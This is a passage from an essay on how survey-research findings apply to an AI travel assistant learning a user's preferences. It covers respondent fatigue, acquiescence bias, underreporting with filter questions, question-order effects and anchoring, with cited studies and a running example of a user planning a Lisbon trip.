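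Random errors do relatively little harm if the assistant only needs to know which attributes matter most, because the errors shrink all the estimated effects in the same proportion. In the hotel study, the internet fee had the strongest influence regardless of how long the descriptions were. Comparing people is riskier, because two groups with identical tastes can appear to differ if one answers less consistently. Clayton and colleagues often found younger, male and non-white respondents less consistent than others, and when they corrected for this, about 5% of the differences between groups changed direction. An assistant could likewise mistake a user who answers hastily for one who doesn't care about the options.

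### From thousands of people to one

Suppose an assistant can learn only from Dana's choices, and she compares 30 pairs of rooms. In about 15 of those pairs, only one room will have an ocean view. If her taste matches the average in the hotel experiment, she will pick the ocean view in about 10 of those 15. Someone who doesn't care about views would have about a 15% chance of picking it at least 10 times. So after 30 comparisons, the assistant could not be confident that Dana likes ocean views.

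The assistant could spot a strong preference much sooner. If Dana picks the ocean view in all of the first six pairs where the view differs, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 64. The preferences that take many comparisons to detect are mostly weak ones, which also do the least damage if the assistant gets them wrong, so a long series of comparisons has limited value even for a user who never tires.

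The participants were also better suited to the task than Dana. They had signed up to answer questions for pay, and many were well practiced. Members of the SSI panel had less practice, and longer descriptions weakened the effect of a shared position on same-sex marriage about twice as much among them as among Mechanical Turk participants. Bansak and colleagues add that people may tire faster when the subject is less familiar than candidates or consumer products. However, the participants' choices were hypothetical, whereas Dana will sleep in the room she picks.

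### Learning and tiring along the way

Economists who study transport and the environment have examined changes over a series of choices more closely. They often use the logit model, in which the chance of choosing option A over option B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(value of A − value of B)))

The number λ, called scale, measures how consistently people choose the option they value more. If A is worth one unit more than B, people choose A 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 62% of the time when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0, they choose at random. Fatigue should therefore lower λ over a series of choices, and learning should raise it.

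In an often-cited paper, Bradley and Daly (1994) found that λ fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) analyses five transport surveys from the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia, in which each person made between 8 and 16 choices in random order. λ did not fall steadily in any of the surveys, and in several it rose. In one group of drivers in Atlanta, it was 23% higher for the eighth choice than for the first.

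Hess and colleagues suggest that the older survey may have bored people because all its pairs came from the same nine options, which reappeared until the researchers could rank them. An assistant that narrows a shortlist of hotels by showing them again in new pairs would repeat options in the same way.

The first choice can also be the least informative. In the Danish survey, people who were not commuting tended so strongly to pick the left-hand option in their first choice that travel time had no clear effect on it. This tendency then faded quickly. With the presidential candidates, by contrast, the first choice was the most informative. Perhaps people know at once how to compare politicians but need practice to trade minutes against money. Two earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review found that people became more consistent over the first six or nine choices and less consistent after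 that.

The average can also stay steady while individuals change in opposite directions. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) point out that learning and fatigue may alter people's tastes as well as the noise in their answers. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for different patterns in different people. In their survey, 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland made 16 choices, each time picking either a plan to save rare fish in a lake, at some cost in tax, or no action. The researchers compared the first eight choices, the next four and the last four because this division generally fitted the data best.

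They estimate that 66% of people had stable tastes and consistency throughout, 12% differed only in the early choices, and about 20% differed both early and late. Hardly anyone changed only at the end. For most people, it was fairly clear whether they belonged to the stable group. Half had at least a 92% probability of being in it, and a quarter had a probability of 22% or less.

The late changes could seriously distort the preferences an assistant infers. About 12% of people showed different tastes in the last four choices. They gave more weight to cost, and their choices no longer showed that they cared, on average, how many species survived. An assistant that weighted all 16 choices equally would treat these late answers as preferences. Allowing for all the patterns also raised the estimate of what a typical person would pay to save a species, from about €25 to about €40.

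These people may not have been tired. Some may have adopted a simpler rule for deciding, or come to understand their own preferences better. Among people whose consistency changed, the late choices were, if anything, less random than those in the middle, which does not look like fatigue. Campbell and colleagues had no outside measure of which answers were right.

### Forty-one comparisons in half an hour

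Steady answers don't mean that the task is easy on the person giving them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis who watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Each participant gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order:

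| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings on a questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min (limit) | 41 of 153 |
| Commenting freely, in speech or text | 6 min 16 s | All |

Shankar and colleagues report that the comparisons caused severe fatigue. Participants rated them more demanding than free comments on every part of a standard workload questionnaire. One person who had just finished the comparisons also found the free comments unusually tiring, which suggests that a tedious method can make the next one more tiring. Participants scored close to the maximum on a clinical scale of communication and social cognition, so trouble understanding the task is unlikely to explain the fatigue.

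This does not contradict the conjoint results. The researchers set the 30-minute limit in advance, so the 41 comparisons reflect people's pace, about 44 seconds each, rather than the point at which answers got worse. The presidential experiment used fewer comparisons, 30. Bansak and colleagues measured the quality of answers but not how people felt. Shankar and colleagues measured burden, and they could not compare the accuracy of the methods because nobody finished the comparisons. Their comparison method was also unusually inefficient because it required every possible pair, which would have taken almost two hours. A system that picked only the most informative pairs would need fewer, though Shankar and colleagues believe even that would be too much for these users.

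Free comments also let people bring up things the researchers had not thought to ask about. In one example from the paper, a user feels unsafe when the robot is on their left, which no number of comparisons between speeds and distances would reveal. Similarly, Dana could compare hotels all evening without mentioning her mother's knee if none of the descriptions includes stairs.

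## Yes and no answers: agreeing to please and denying to avoid follow-ups

Asking "Does either traveller have trouble with stairs?" would have revealed the knee problem. Yes/no questions like this are quick to answer, and a chat window can offer the two replies as buttons. However, two biases affect the answers. Acquiescence pushes people towards yes, while motivated underreporting pushes them towards no because they notice that each yes brings more questions. Which way Dana leans may therefore depend on how the assistant words its question and whether her last yes led to more questions.

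### Why people agree

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than a hundred studies have found that some people agree with almost any statement. It describes three explanations, each with some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament and say yes to avoid friction. Others take the statement as a sign of what the researcher believes, and defer because the researcher seems to have higher status or know more. The third explanation is satisficing, in which people stop thinking about the question early. People tend to look first for reasons a claim might be true, so those who stop early have found only reasons to agree.

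Suppose the assistant writes, "You want the cheaper one, right?" Dana may say yes because it feels awkward to correct a helper, or because she assumes an assistant that has just compared forty hotels can recognize a good deal. Or she may think of the savings and reply before considering that the cheaper hotel has no lift.

These explanations lead to different predictions about how users answer an assistant. If people agree out of politeness, they should agree less with an assistant than with a face-to-face interviewer. If they agree out of deference, they may agree more with an assistant that sounds like an expert. If they are satisficing, the assistant's manner matters less than how hard the question is and how tired the user is.

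### Turning the question round

Researchers measure acquiescence by randomly splitting people into two groups and showing each group one of two opposite statements. In one experiment by Saris and colleagues, one group read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding, and the other read that they rarely do. If nobody acquiesces, the share who agree with "usually" should equal the share who disagree with "rarely". If the first share is larger, some people are probably agreeing regardless of what the statement says.

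The test works best when the two statements are exact opposites, which "usually" and "rarely" are not. Someone who thinks doctors do this half the time can honestly disagree with both, so the test underestimates acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, mostly avoided this by adding or removing the word "not". They asked people in the United States and China 53 questions, many from earlier studies, about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories. Each person saw either the original wording of a question or its reverse, chosen at random.

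In 52 of the 53 cases, more people appeared to believe the claim when they saw the original wording, where agreeing meant believing. Some of the gaps were large:

| Claim | Believers, original wording | Believers, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Donald Trump refused in a 2016 debate to say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
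| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The bias made people look better informed than they were on the first two claims, which are true, but it makes them look more gullible when a claim is false. The largest gap for a false claim, 43 percentage points, came when Hill and Roberts asked Chinese respondents whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States. The rarer a belief is, the larger the share of its apparent believers who are only acquiescing.

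People may also misread a sentence with "not" in it, but this can't explain the whole pattern. When only a minority hold a belief, as with violence at elections, misreading the reversed version would add believers, because most of the people misreading it would be nonbelievers whose answers would count as belief. The reversed version produced half as many believers as the original.

The one exception was a question about whether the government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, where the reversed wording raised belief by 12.5 points. Hill and Roberts suspect that they phrased the reversal badly. The bias was, if anything, slightly larger among the 35 questions with an unambiguous reversal than among the rest.

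The study suggests that people often say yes because they don't know the answer, even when they are paying attention and would like to be right. Most participants answered on a screen with no interviewer present, so people can acquiesce without having anyone to be polite to. Everyone in the analysis had passed an attention check, and paying people for correct answers did not seem to remove the bias. The gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the questions concerned American rumours that people there had never heard of. Dana doesn't know the answer either when the assistant asks whether she would enjoy staying in Alfama, a neighbourhood she has never seen.

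### Who agrees, and with what

Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among people with less education, people who were poor with numbers, younger people, and people at either political extreme. A bias that varies between groups can make them appear to differ when they don't. Hill and Roberts cite an example from *The American Voter* (1960). Earlier researchers had concluded that less educated people were more authoritarian, but their questionnaire counted every "agree" as an authoritarian answer. The whole difference came from less educated people agreeing more.

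Whether people acquiesce also depends on the content of the claim, although acquiescence is usually defined as agreeing regardless of content. Hill and Roberts reused a set of fake news headlines from the 2016 election and scored belief from 0 to 1, with "don't know" as 0.5. When a headline did not suit people's politics, their average score was 0.38 with either the original or the reversed wording. When it did, the average was 0.15 higher with the original wording but only 0.08 higher with the reversed one. The wording of these headlines therefore mostly affected people who had some reason to like the claim. By analogy, Dana may be most likely to agree with an assistant's guess when it is pleasant, for example that she is an adventurous eater.

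To correct for the bias in a survey, Hill and Roberts average the two versions. If acquiescence adds the same amount to the first figure that it takes from the second, then for the FBI question

belief = (64 + 22) ÷ 2 = 43%

bias = (64 − 22) ÷ 2 = 21 points

They acknowledge that the assumption of equal bias in both versions can't be tested. If nobody would reject both versions, the same figures also imply that 22% of people believe the claim whatever the wording and 42% would agree with either version. The average counts half of that 42% as believers, although some of them may have no belief about the claim. Saris and colleagues make a similar objection to questionnaires that mix statements worded in both directions, because people who agree with everything end up in the middle of the scale and there is no reason to think they belong there.

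An assistant can treat contradictions as a warning, even though it can't average over a thousand people. If Dana says yes to guided tours and later says yes to exploring without a guide, she may want one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, or she may be agreeing to everything. In either case, the assistant should not yet book four days of tours. Following up takes one extra question, which is a lot in a dialogue of eight, so it makes sense only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

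### Offering the answers themselves

The usual advice for avoiding acquiescence is to stop asking people whether they agree. Instead of asking whether they agree that their health is excellent, a survey can ask "How is your health?" and offer "excellent", "good", "fair" and "bad". Researchers call this an item-specific question because its answer options are specific to the topic it asks about.

Item-specific questions also take one less step to answer. To respond to "I am generally a happy person", people have to decide how happy they are and then convert this into a degree of agreement. The conversion can go wrong, since someone who is always happy may disagree because "generally" is too weak. "Strongly disagree" could mean that the person is very unhappy, or that they are quite sure they are neither happy nor unhappy. Similarly, if an assistant asks Dana "Would you like moderately full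 days?", a "no" could mean that she wants to do more or that she wants to rest.

Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a set of interviews with random samples in many countries. People answered three questions in one format and then, about an hour later, answered them again in another. With random groups getting different combinations, a statistical model can split the differences between people's answers into three parts: their opinions, their habits in using a particular format, and random error. In simplified form,

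answer = h × steady part + random error

steady part = v × opinion + m × habit with the format

Saris and colleagues use "quality" for the share of the differences between people's answers that comes from their opinions, which equals h² × v². For one agree/disagree question, h² was 0.59 and v² was 0.68, so its quality was 0.40. They call v² validity, but it isn't based on any outside measure of what people think. It is low when people answer different questions alike merely because the questions share a format, as acquiescent people would.

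| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 ("usually"), 0.18–0.20 ("rarely") |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| What immigration does to the country | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

Answers with a quality of 0.76 correlate with opinions at 0.87, while those with a quality of 0.40 correlate at only 0.63. Offering more degrees of agreement did not help. In the last experiment, an 11-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" did worse than a 5-point one.

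The first row leaves out a third question about doctors, whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. That question's quality was about 0.2 in the item-specific format and between 0.2 and 0.5 in the others, probably because patients can't know what their doctors are not telling them, which better answer options can't fix.

Part of the gap may also come from when people answered. In three of the four experiments, the item-specific questions came first and the agree/disagree questions about an hour later. The experiment on jobs reversed the order and had the smallest gap. The question about admitting immigrants allows a fairer comparison because one group answered the item-specific version both times. Its quality fell from between 0.85 and 0.89 to about 0.76 the second time, still well above the 0.44 to 0.51 for agree/disagree questions asked then. So the order explains some of the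 difference, but the format probably explains more.

It is unclear how much of this is acquiescence. People may agree with everything, or each person may use "strongly agree" in their own consistent way, and the model can't separate the two. In the job experiment, which used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true", habits with the format had almost no influence, and the gap came from random error. People know how varied their own work is, so they may be less inclined to agree automatically with statements about it, but the different scale could also explain the result.

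Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, question whether rewriting agree/disagree questions as item-specific ones helps at all. They used two rounds of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare the two formats on political efficacy, the feeling that one can understand and influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable than the agree/disagree ones, and they were no more valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. They conclude that either agree/disagree questions do little damage or item-specific ones do not fix the problem.

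Their test is closer to what survey researchers usually mean by validity, because it measures whether answers relate to other things as they should. Saris and colleagues covered far more countries and topics, but their result depends on a model. Neither study checked answers against an independent record of what people thought, and no such record exists for most opinions. So I don't expect new answer options to fix a bad question, but an assistant loses little by using the direct form, since it has no old data series to stay consistent with.

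The direct form of "You want the cheaper one, right?" is a choice between the room at 90 euros without a lift and the one at 120 with a lift. Dana can no longer just agree, and she can see what she would give up. She may still choose wrongly, as people in the conjoint experiments did about one time in seven, but her errors no longer favour the assistant's guess. The American National Election Study has a similar format for beliefs. Respondents see two opposite statements, say which is more likely to be true, and then say how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats do, though some may remain in the answers about confidence.

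### How a yes comes to cost more questions

Many yes/no questions are filter questions, like the one about eggs in the phone calls to Liberian and Malawian families. There are two common ways to arrange them. In the interleafed format, the follow-up questions come immediately after each yes. In the grouped format, people answer a whole set of filter questions first and get all the follow-ups afterwards. If Dana says yes to everything, the assistant's questions would come in this order:

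| Position | Interleafed | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book restaurants? | Book restaurants? |
| 2 | What kind of food? | Book guided tours? |
| 3 | At what price? | Book museum tickets? |
| 4 | Book guided tours? | What kind of food? |
| 5 | Which sights? | At what price? |
| 6 | How long a tour? | Which sights? |
| 7 | Book museum tickets? | How long a tour? |

The first question is the same in both formats, and Dana doesn't yet know what a yes will lead to. By position 4 of the interleafed version, she has learned that a yes brings two more questions, which she can avoid by saying no to tours. In the grouped version, she answers all three filter questions before seeing any follow-ups, so she has no reason to say no just to avoid them.

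Experiments on mental health had already found fewer yes answers in the interleafed format, but people might have been avoiding an embarrassing subject rather than extra questions. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) therefore used mainly harmless topics in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*. People still generally said yes less often in the interleafed format. The effect grew as they went through more filter questions, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both results fit the idea that people learn that a yes leads to more questions and then say no to avoid them.

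The size of the effect varies. Eckman (2021), in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, cites an American web survey of 1,215 people in which the interleafed format reduced yes answers by 11.4 percentage points. In face-to-face interviews with 304 people in Maryland, the reduction was 3.3 points and of borderline significance. People may find it harder to deny things to an interviewer's face, but the studies also differed in other ways.

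Eckman estimated how much this distorts the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which helps determine the official American inflation rate. The survey asks hundreds of filter questions, many of them interleafed, and the typical first interview takes 75 minutes. In an earlier inquiry, half of the interviewers said that respondents frequently learn to avoid saying yes. Eckman could not experiment on the survey itself, so 2,198 members of an online panel answered a short imitation of it, with 16 filter questions about utilities, clothing and insurance in a randomly chosen format. A statistical model based on their answers predicted that the official respondents would have reported about 5 percentage points more purchases in the grouped format. This estimate depends on online volunteers and official respondents reacting to the format in much the same way.

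### Checking the answers against records

The extra yeses in the grouped format could be false, and the interleafed answers could be the accurate ones. The grouped format asks its yes/no questions one after another, and an acquiescent person might say yes to all of them. Counting yeses cannot show which format is more accurate, because agreeing to please and denying to avoid follow-ups both predict more yeses in the grouped format.

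In *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested the two explanations by linking telephone survey answers to administrative records. If people underreport to avoid follow-ups, the interleafed format should contain more noes where the records show a yes, whereas acquiescence should produce more yeses in the grouped format where the records show a no. The results strongly supported underreporting and gave less support to acquiescence. They were also the first clear evidence that people answer filter questions more accurately in the grouped format.

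Three years earlier, Kreuter and colleagues had checked some of their respondents' answers and found no sign that grouping made the answers more accurate. The 2014 survey was a more direct test because it was designed to compare the two explanations, but one success and one failure are not enough to show that grouping is a reliable remedy. Eckman and colleagues also found that underreporting does not always occur. The Bangladesh experiment on household assets may be another case without underreporting, but it varied the timing of the questions and not their format, so people could have underreported as much on early questions as on late ones.

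Eckman's online overview of this research, *Motivated Misreporting*, describes an experiment with Daikeler and two other colleagues that tested whether smartphones worsen underreporting, since a small screen makes every follow-up question more tedious. They randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to answer on a phone or a computer. The interleafed format lowered the number of yeses on both devices, but phone users said yes no less often than computer users. Phone users did give poorer answers to the follow-up questions, especially in the grouped format. The extra burden seems to have made people answer less carefully without making them more likely to avoid the questions.

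Users of an assistant that remembers them could also learn, over months, which answers keep the dialogue short. Research on repeated surveys is reassuring. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, ran the experiment in two consecutive rounds of a monthly panel. The interleafed format again produced fewer yeses, but answers did not get worse in the second round. Eckman and Bach (2021), in *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey*, followed 10,416 people through four interviews and found that their answers tended to improve. People who agree to four interviews may be unusually conscientious, though the result also held in a larger group who completed two.

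### The price of grouping

Grouping filter questions also causes problems, because people have to return to a subject they have already left. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) reports on 59 interviews at the US Census Bureau about household purchases. A section could contain as many as 37 filter questions, and one interviewer wrote about a respondent that "the grouping was a disaster". When the follow-ups came, some people didn't remember saying yes, even when the interviewer reminded them. Others described the wrong purchase or realised that they had reported the same one twice.

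Fifteen people tried both formats, and ten strongly preferred the interleafed one. They found it easier to give an item's price while they were already thinking about the purchase. Of the five who preferred grouping, three had reported purchases twice. The interviews could not show which format was more accurate, because nobody checked the purchases. But Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers to follow-up questions in the grouped format, which also favors the interleafed format.

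The same trade-off appears when a survey asks about a series of similar things, such as past jobs. One version asks how many jobs a person has had, then asks about each one. The other asks about the first job in detail, then whether there was another, and so on. Eckman and Kreuter (2018) compared the two in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*. They thought going job by job might help people remember, but people might also learn that every further job brings four more questions. About 1,100 people in Germany took the web survey, and 679 of them agreed to have their answers linked to employment records. People reported more jobs when they first had to say how many there were, but the version with the more accurate count got worse answers to the follow-up questions.

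Assistants often ask "Anything else?" after finishing with one requirement. If Dana mentions the knee and then has to answer four questions about it, she may decide not to mention that her mother also needs to eat at regular times. An assistant could instead ask her to list everything it should plan around and ask about the details afterwards. With only two or three items, all visible on the screen, she is unlikely to forget what she listed, so an assistant would probably lose less by grouping than the Census Bureau's interviewers did.

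### When the assistant's questions branch

All of these experiments on underreporting used surveys, with interviewers or web forms. None tested whether people learn to say no to an AI assistant, so for assistants the effect is only a prediction. It is plausible because software can easily ask follow-up questions after every yes. In surveys, the effect grows with the number of filter questions, which suggests that it would be much smaller for an assistant that asks two questions with follow-ups than for one that asks ten.

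However, Dana's stake in the holiday should make her answer accurately about serious needs, as long as she sees that if she denies any trouble with stairs, her mother will have to climb them. It helps little with a question such as "Any accessibility requirements?", because she may think of wheelchairs, say no, and be glad to have avoided a form.

A no can also be sincere. If booking restaurants means answering four more questions, Dana may prefer to find somewhere to eat when she gets there. Denying a real purchase in a survey is an error, but Dana has made a reasonable decision about her own time. The assistant makes a mistake only if it concludes that she doesn't care about food, and the mistake is worse if it stores that conclusion for her next trip. It would do better to record that she declined the booking, and perhaps offer a good default that requires no further answers.

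Smaller changes to the questions may also help. *The salience of survey burden and its effect on response behavior* (Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau, 2019) reports telephone and web experiments in which people said yes more often when the follow-up questions varied a little and the task was less repetitive. They said yes less often when the screen greyed out questions they no longer had to answer. An assistant's form that visibly shrinks after each no would show Dana what she gains by saying no. Easier follow-ups should also reduce the temptation to say no, since Kreuter and colleagues found a larger effect with difficult ones.

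If an assistant uses leading questions and asks follow-up questions after each yes, the two biases could affect different answers in the same dialogue. Dana might accept guided tours because the assistant suggests them first, answer four questions about guides and meeting points, and then turn down museum tickets to avoid four more. The assistant would conclude that she prefers tours to museums, but it might have concluded the opposite if it had asked about museums first.

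## Question order: how earlier questions change later answers

Dana turned down museum tickets because she had learned from the questions about tours that a yes leads to more questions. But question order can also change the answers of someone who isn't trying to save effort. An earlier question may commit them to a principle or introduce a price they had never thought about. Survey researchers call this a question-order effect. Fatigue makes answers to later questions worse, whereas an order effect can lead equally careful people to give different answers.

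### Towards the earlier question or away from it

In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. Another group was first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. About 90% said yes, and 73% then said yes to Communist reporters in the United States. They had just claimed a freedom for their own side and found it hard to refuse it to the other. This is assimilation, in which a later answer moves towards what an earlier question raised.

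Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When the question about Communist reporters came first, 55% said yes, compared with 75% when it came second. The effect had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 20, mostly because more people accepted Communist reporters when that question came first.

In a contrast effect, the later answer moves away from what the earlier question raised. Schuman and Presser also asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes. When it followed a question about a pregnancy where the baby probably has a serious defect, only 48% did. More than four in five people said yes to the question about the defect, and not wanting another child may have seemed a weak reason by comparison. Some people may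 also have assumed that the second question excluded pregnancies with a probable defect, since they had just been asked about those.

Neither order gives the true level of support. People who had thought about reciprocity before answering were arguably better informed about their own principles than those who had not. The same effect could change Dana's answers if the assistant asks whether she would pay extra for a ground-floor room for her mother and then asks the same about a river view. She may say no to the view because it now seems frivolous, but she might have said yes if the assistant had asked about it first. If she will have to choose between the two when she books, the answer she gives after considering the ground-floor room is probably more useful.

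### A famous result that went the other way

The best-known order effect concerns happiness. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked German adults how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question did, as though people were judging their whole lives by the relationship they had just rated. A third group also rated their relationship first but was told in advance that both questions were coming, and their ratings correlated at only 0.18. They may have taken "life as a whole" to mean everything else, since they had already reported on their relationship. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, had named these two patterns part-whole assimilation and part-whole contrast.

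The original comparison of the two orders used about a hundred people. Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known studies, repeated the comparison with more than 7,000. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when the life question did, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. According to Replication Index, a blog that is very critical of the original work, other researchers had already found much weaker effects that were often not statistically reliable. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used interviews that asked the same people about their satisfaction more than once, and found that the topics discussed in between had only small effects on the final rating.

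Question order may still matter for some people. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese participants to the best areas of their lives, particularly when they rated those areas first. But *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* points out that even a real effect of this kind would not rule out stable underlying knowledge of one's well-being.

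People have a lot of practice judging how their own lives are going, while few Americans in 1948 had a settled view on visas for Communist reporters. That may be why the order effect on life satisfaction largely vanished and the one on visas survived a repeat, though the studies differ in many other ways. If so, the order of the questions should have little effect on what Dana says about early flights, which she dislikes, but more on what she says about river views.

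### Prices from a Social Security number

In all these cases, the person may already have had an opinion that the earlier question only shifted. A stronger claim is that people form some preferences only while answering a question about them. Researchers call these constructed preferences.

The classic evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. The decisions were real, because each student had a chance of having to buy one product based on either answer.

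| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

A number that influences a later estimate in this way is called an anchor. Here the anchor tripled what students would pay, yet more than 95% of them still valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the prices are consistent with one another.

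They explain this by proposing that people have a range of prices they might pay. Suppose a student's range for the average wine is $5 to $30. She would easily refuse to pay $40, but $25 falls inside her range, so the range doesn't determine her answer, and she has to give one anyway. If she says yes, her answer becomes a precedent. The rare wine is better, so it must now be worth more than $25 to her.

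The students might have been guessing at shop prices, so the other experiments used things with no shop price. In most of them, people listened to an unpleasant noise over headphones and then said how much money they would want to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students priced noises of three lengths, either from shortest to longest or the other way round:

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
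|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 (100 seconds) | $5.56 (300 seconds) | $7.15 (600 seconds) |
| Longest first | $5.16 (600 seconds) | $3.65 (300 seconds) | $2.01 (100 seconds) |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises, but students asked $1.91 more for the same 300-second noise when it followed a shorter noise than when it followed a longer one. They had no clear idea what to ask for the first noise, so the opening prices for 100 and 600 seconds were fairly close. Each group then adjusted up or down from its first price.

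The first number also outweighed later ones. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students how much they would want to be paid to hear each of three different noises. Before each answer, a question mentioned a sum of money, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other. For the third noise, the group that had just been given the 90-cent figure asked for 45 cents on average, while the group that had just been given the 10-cent figure asked for 63. If an assistant opens with an unreasonable figure, a reasonable one later may not undo its effect.

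The anchor made no difference when the students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. It had changed the price they put on the noise, but not how unpleasant they found it compared with other things. Anchors can also affect choices that don't involve money. When people had to choose between a nasty drink and a spell of noise, those first asked about one minute of noise would accept up to 82 seconds of it, while those first asked about three minutes would accept up to 162.

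### How well the effect has held up

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares other researchers' earlier attempts at the product experiment, which had mixed results. Bergman and colleagues found the effect in Sweden for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no effect among 78 American students, and those with the highest numbers offered, if anything, slightly less than those with the lowest.

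Yoon and colleagues then ran their own versions. In the first, with 116 students, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered between 1.3 and 1.8 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, compared with 2 to 3.5 times in the original. On average, each extra dollar in the anchor added 19 cents to their offers. The effect appeared again in two more experiments, one of which gave people a different number for each product. So the effect seems real under these conditions, but smaller than in the original study.

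A failed attempt to repeat one of the noise experiments is less informative than it sounds. Maniadis, Tufano and List found that the high anchor raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect, and that the difference could be due to chance. In the research-methods blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) point out that the result is also compatible with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall.

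The strongest evidence against the effect comes from *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and 9.90 euros, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. Those with high rolls asked for 6.07 euros and those with low rolls for 5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the selling price by about 2 cents, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than 14 cents.

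Ioannidis and colleagues think the difference depends on whether people believe the number is informative. In their review of 19 studies, anchors had a sizable effect when they were informative or might have seemed so, and no effect when people could plainly see they were random. But the plainly random anchors came from only two papers, including their own. They also had to judge which anchors might have seemed informative, and they put a closely related experiment by Yoon and Fong in that group even though its numbers came from cards. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, card numbers had about as much effect as Social Security numbers, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

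*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results on every kind of numerical judgment, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds a large overall effect that remains after correcting for publication bias. It also finds that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

This dispute matters less for an assistant than for economic theory, because users will seldom think an assistant's number is random. If it asks, "Would 150 euros a night be all right?", Dana will reasonably assume that decent rooms in Lisbon cost about that much. If they do, she has learned something useful, and it makes sense for her to change her limit. But if the number came from a default setting or from the average of all hotels, including luxury ones, she has changed her budget because of a false belief about prices.

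### Why consistent answers prove little

Suppose an assistant asks Dana whether she would pay 150 euros for a plain room. She agrees, then says 180 for a room with a view and 120 for one near the airport. If the assistant had opened with 90, she might have said 90, 108 and 72. In both cases the view adds a fifth to the price and the airport takes a fifth off, so her answers are equally consistent. That consistency shows that she remembers her first answer and prefers a view to being near the airport, but the assistant may mistake it for evidence that she had a budget before it asked.

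More generally, orderly behaviour is weak evidence of preferences. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that even shoppers choosing at random from what they can afford would buy less of a product when its price rises.

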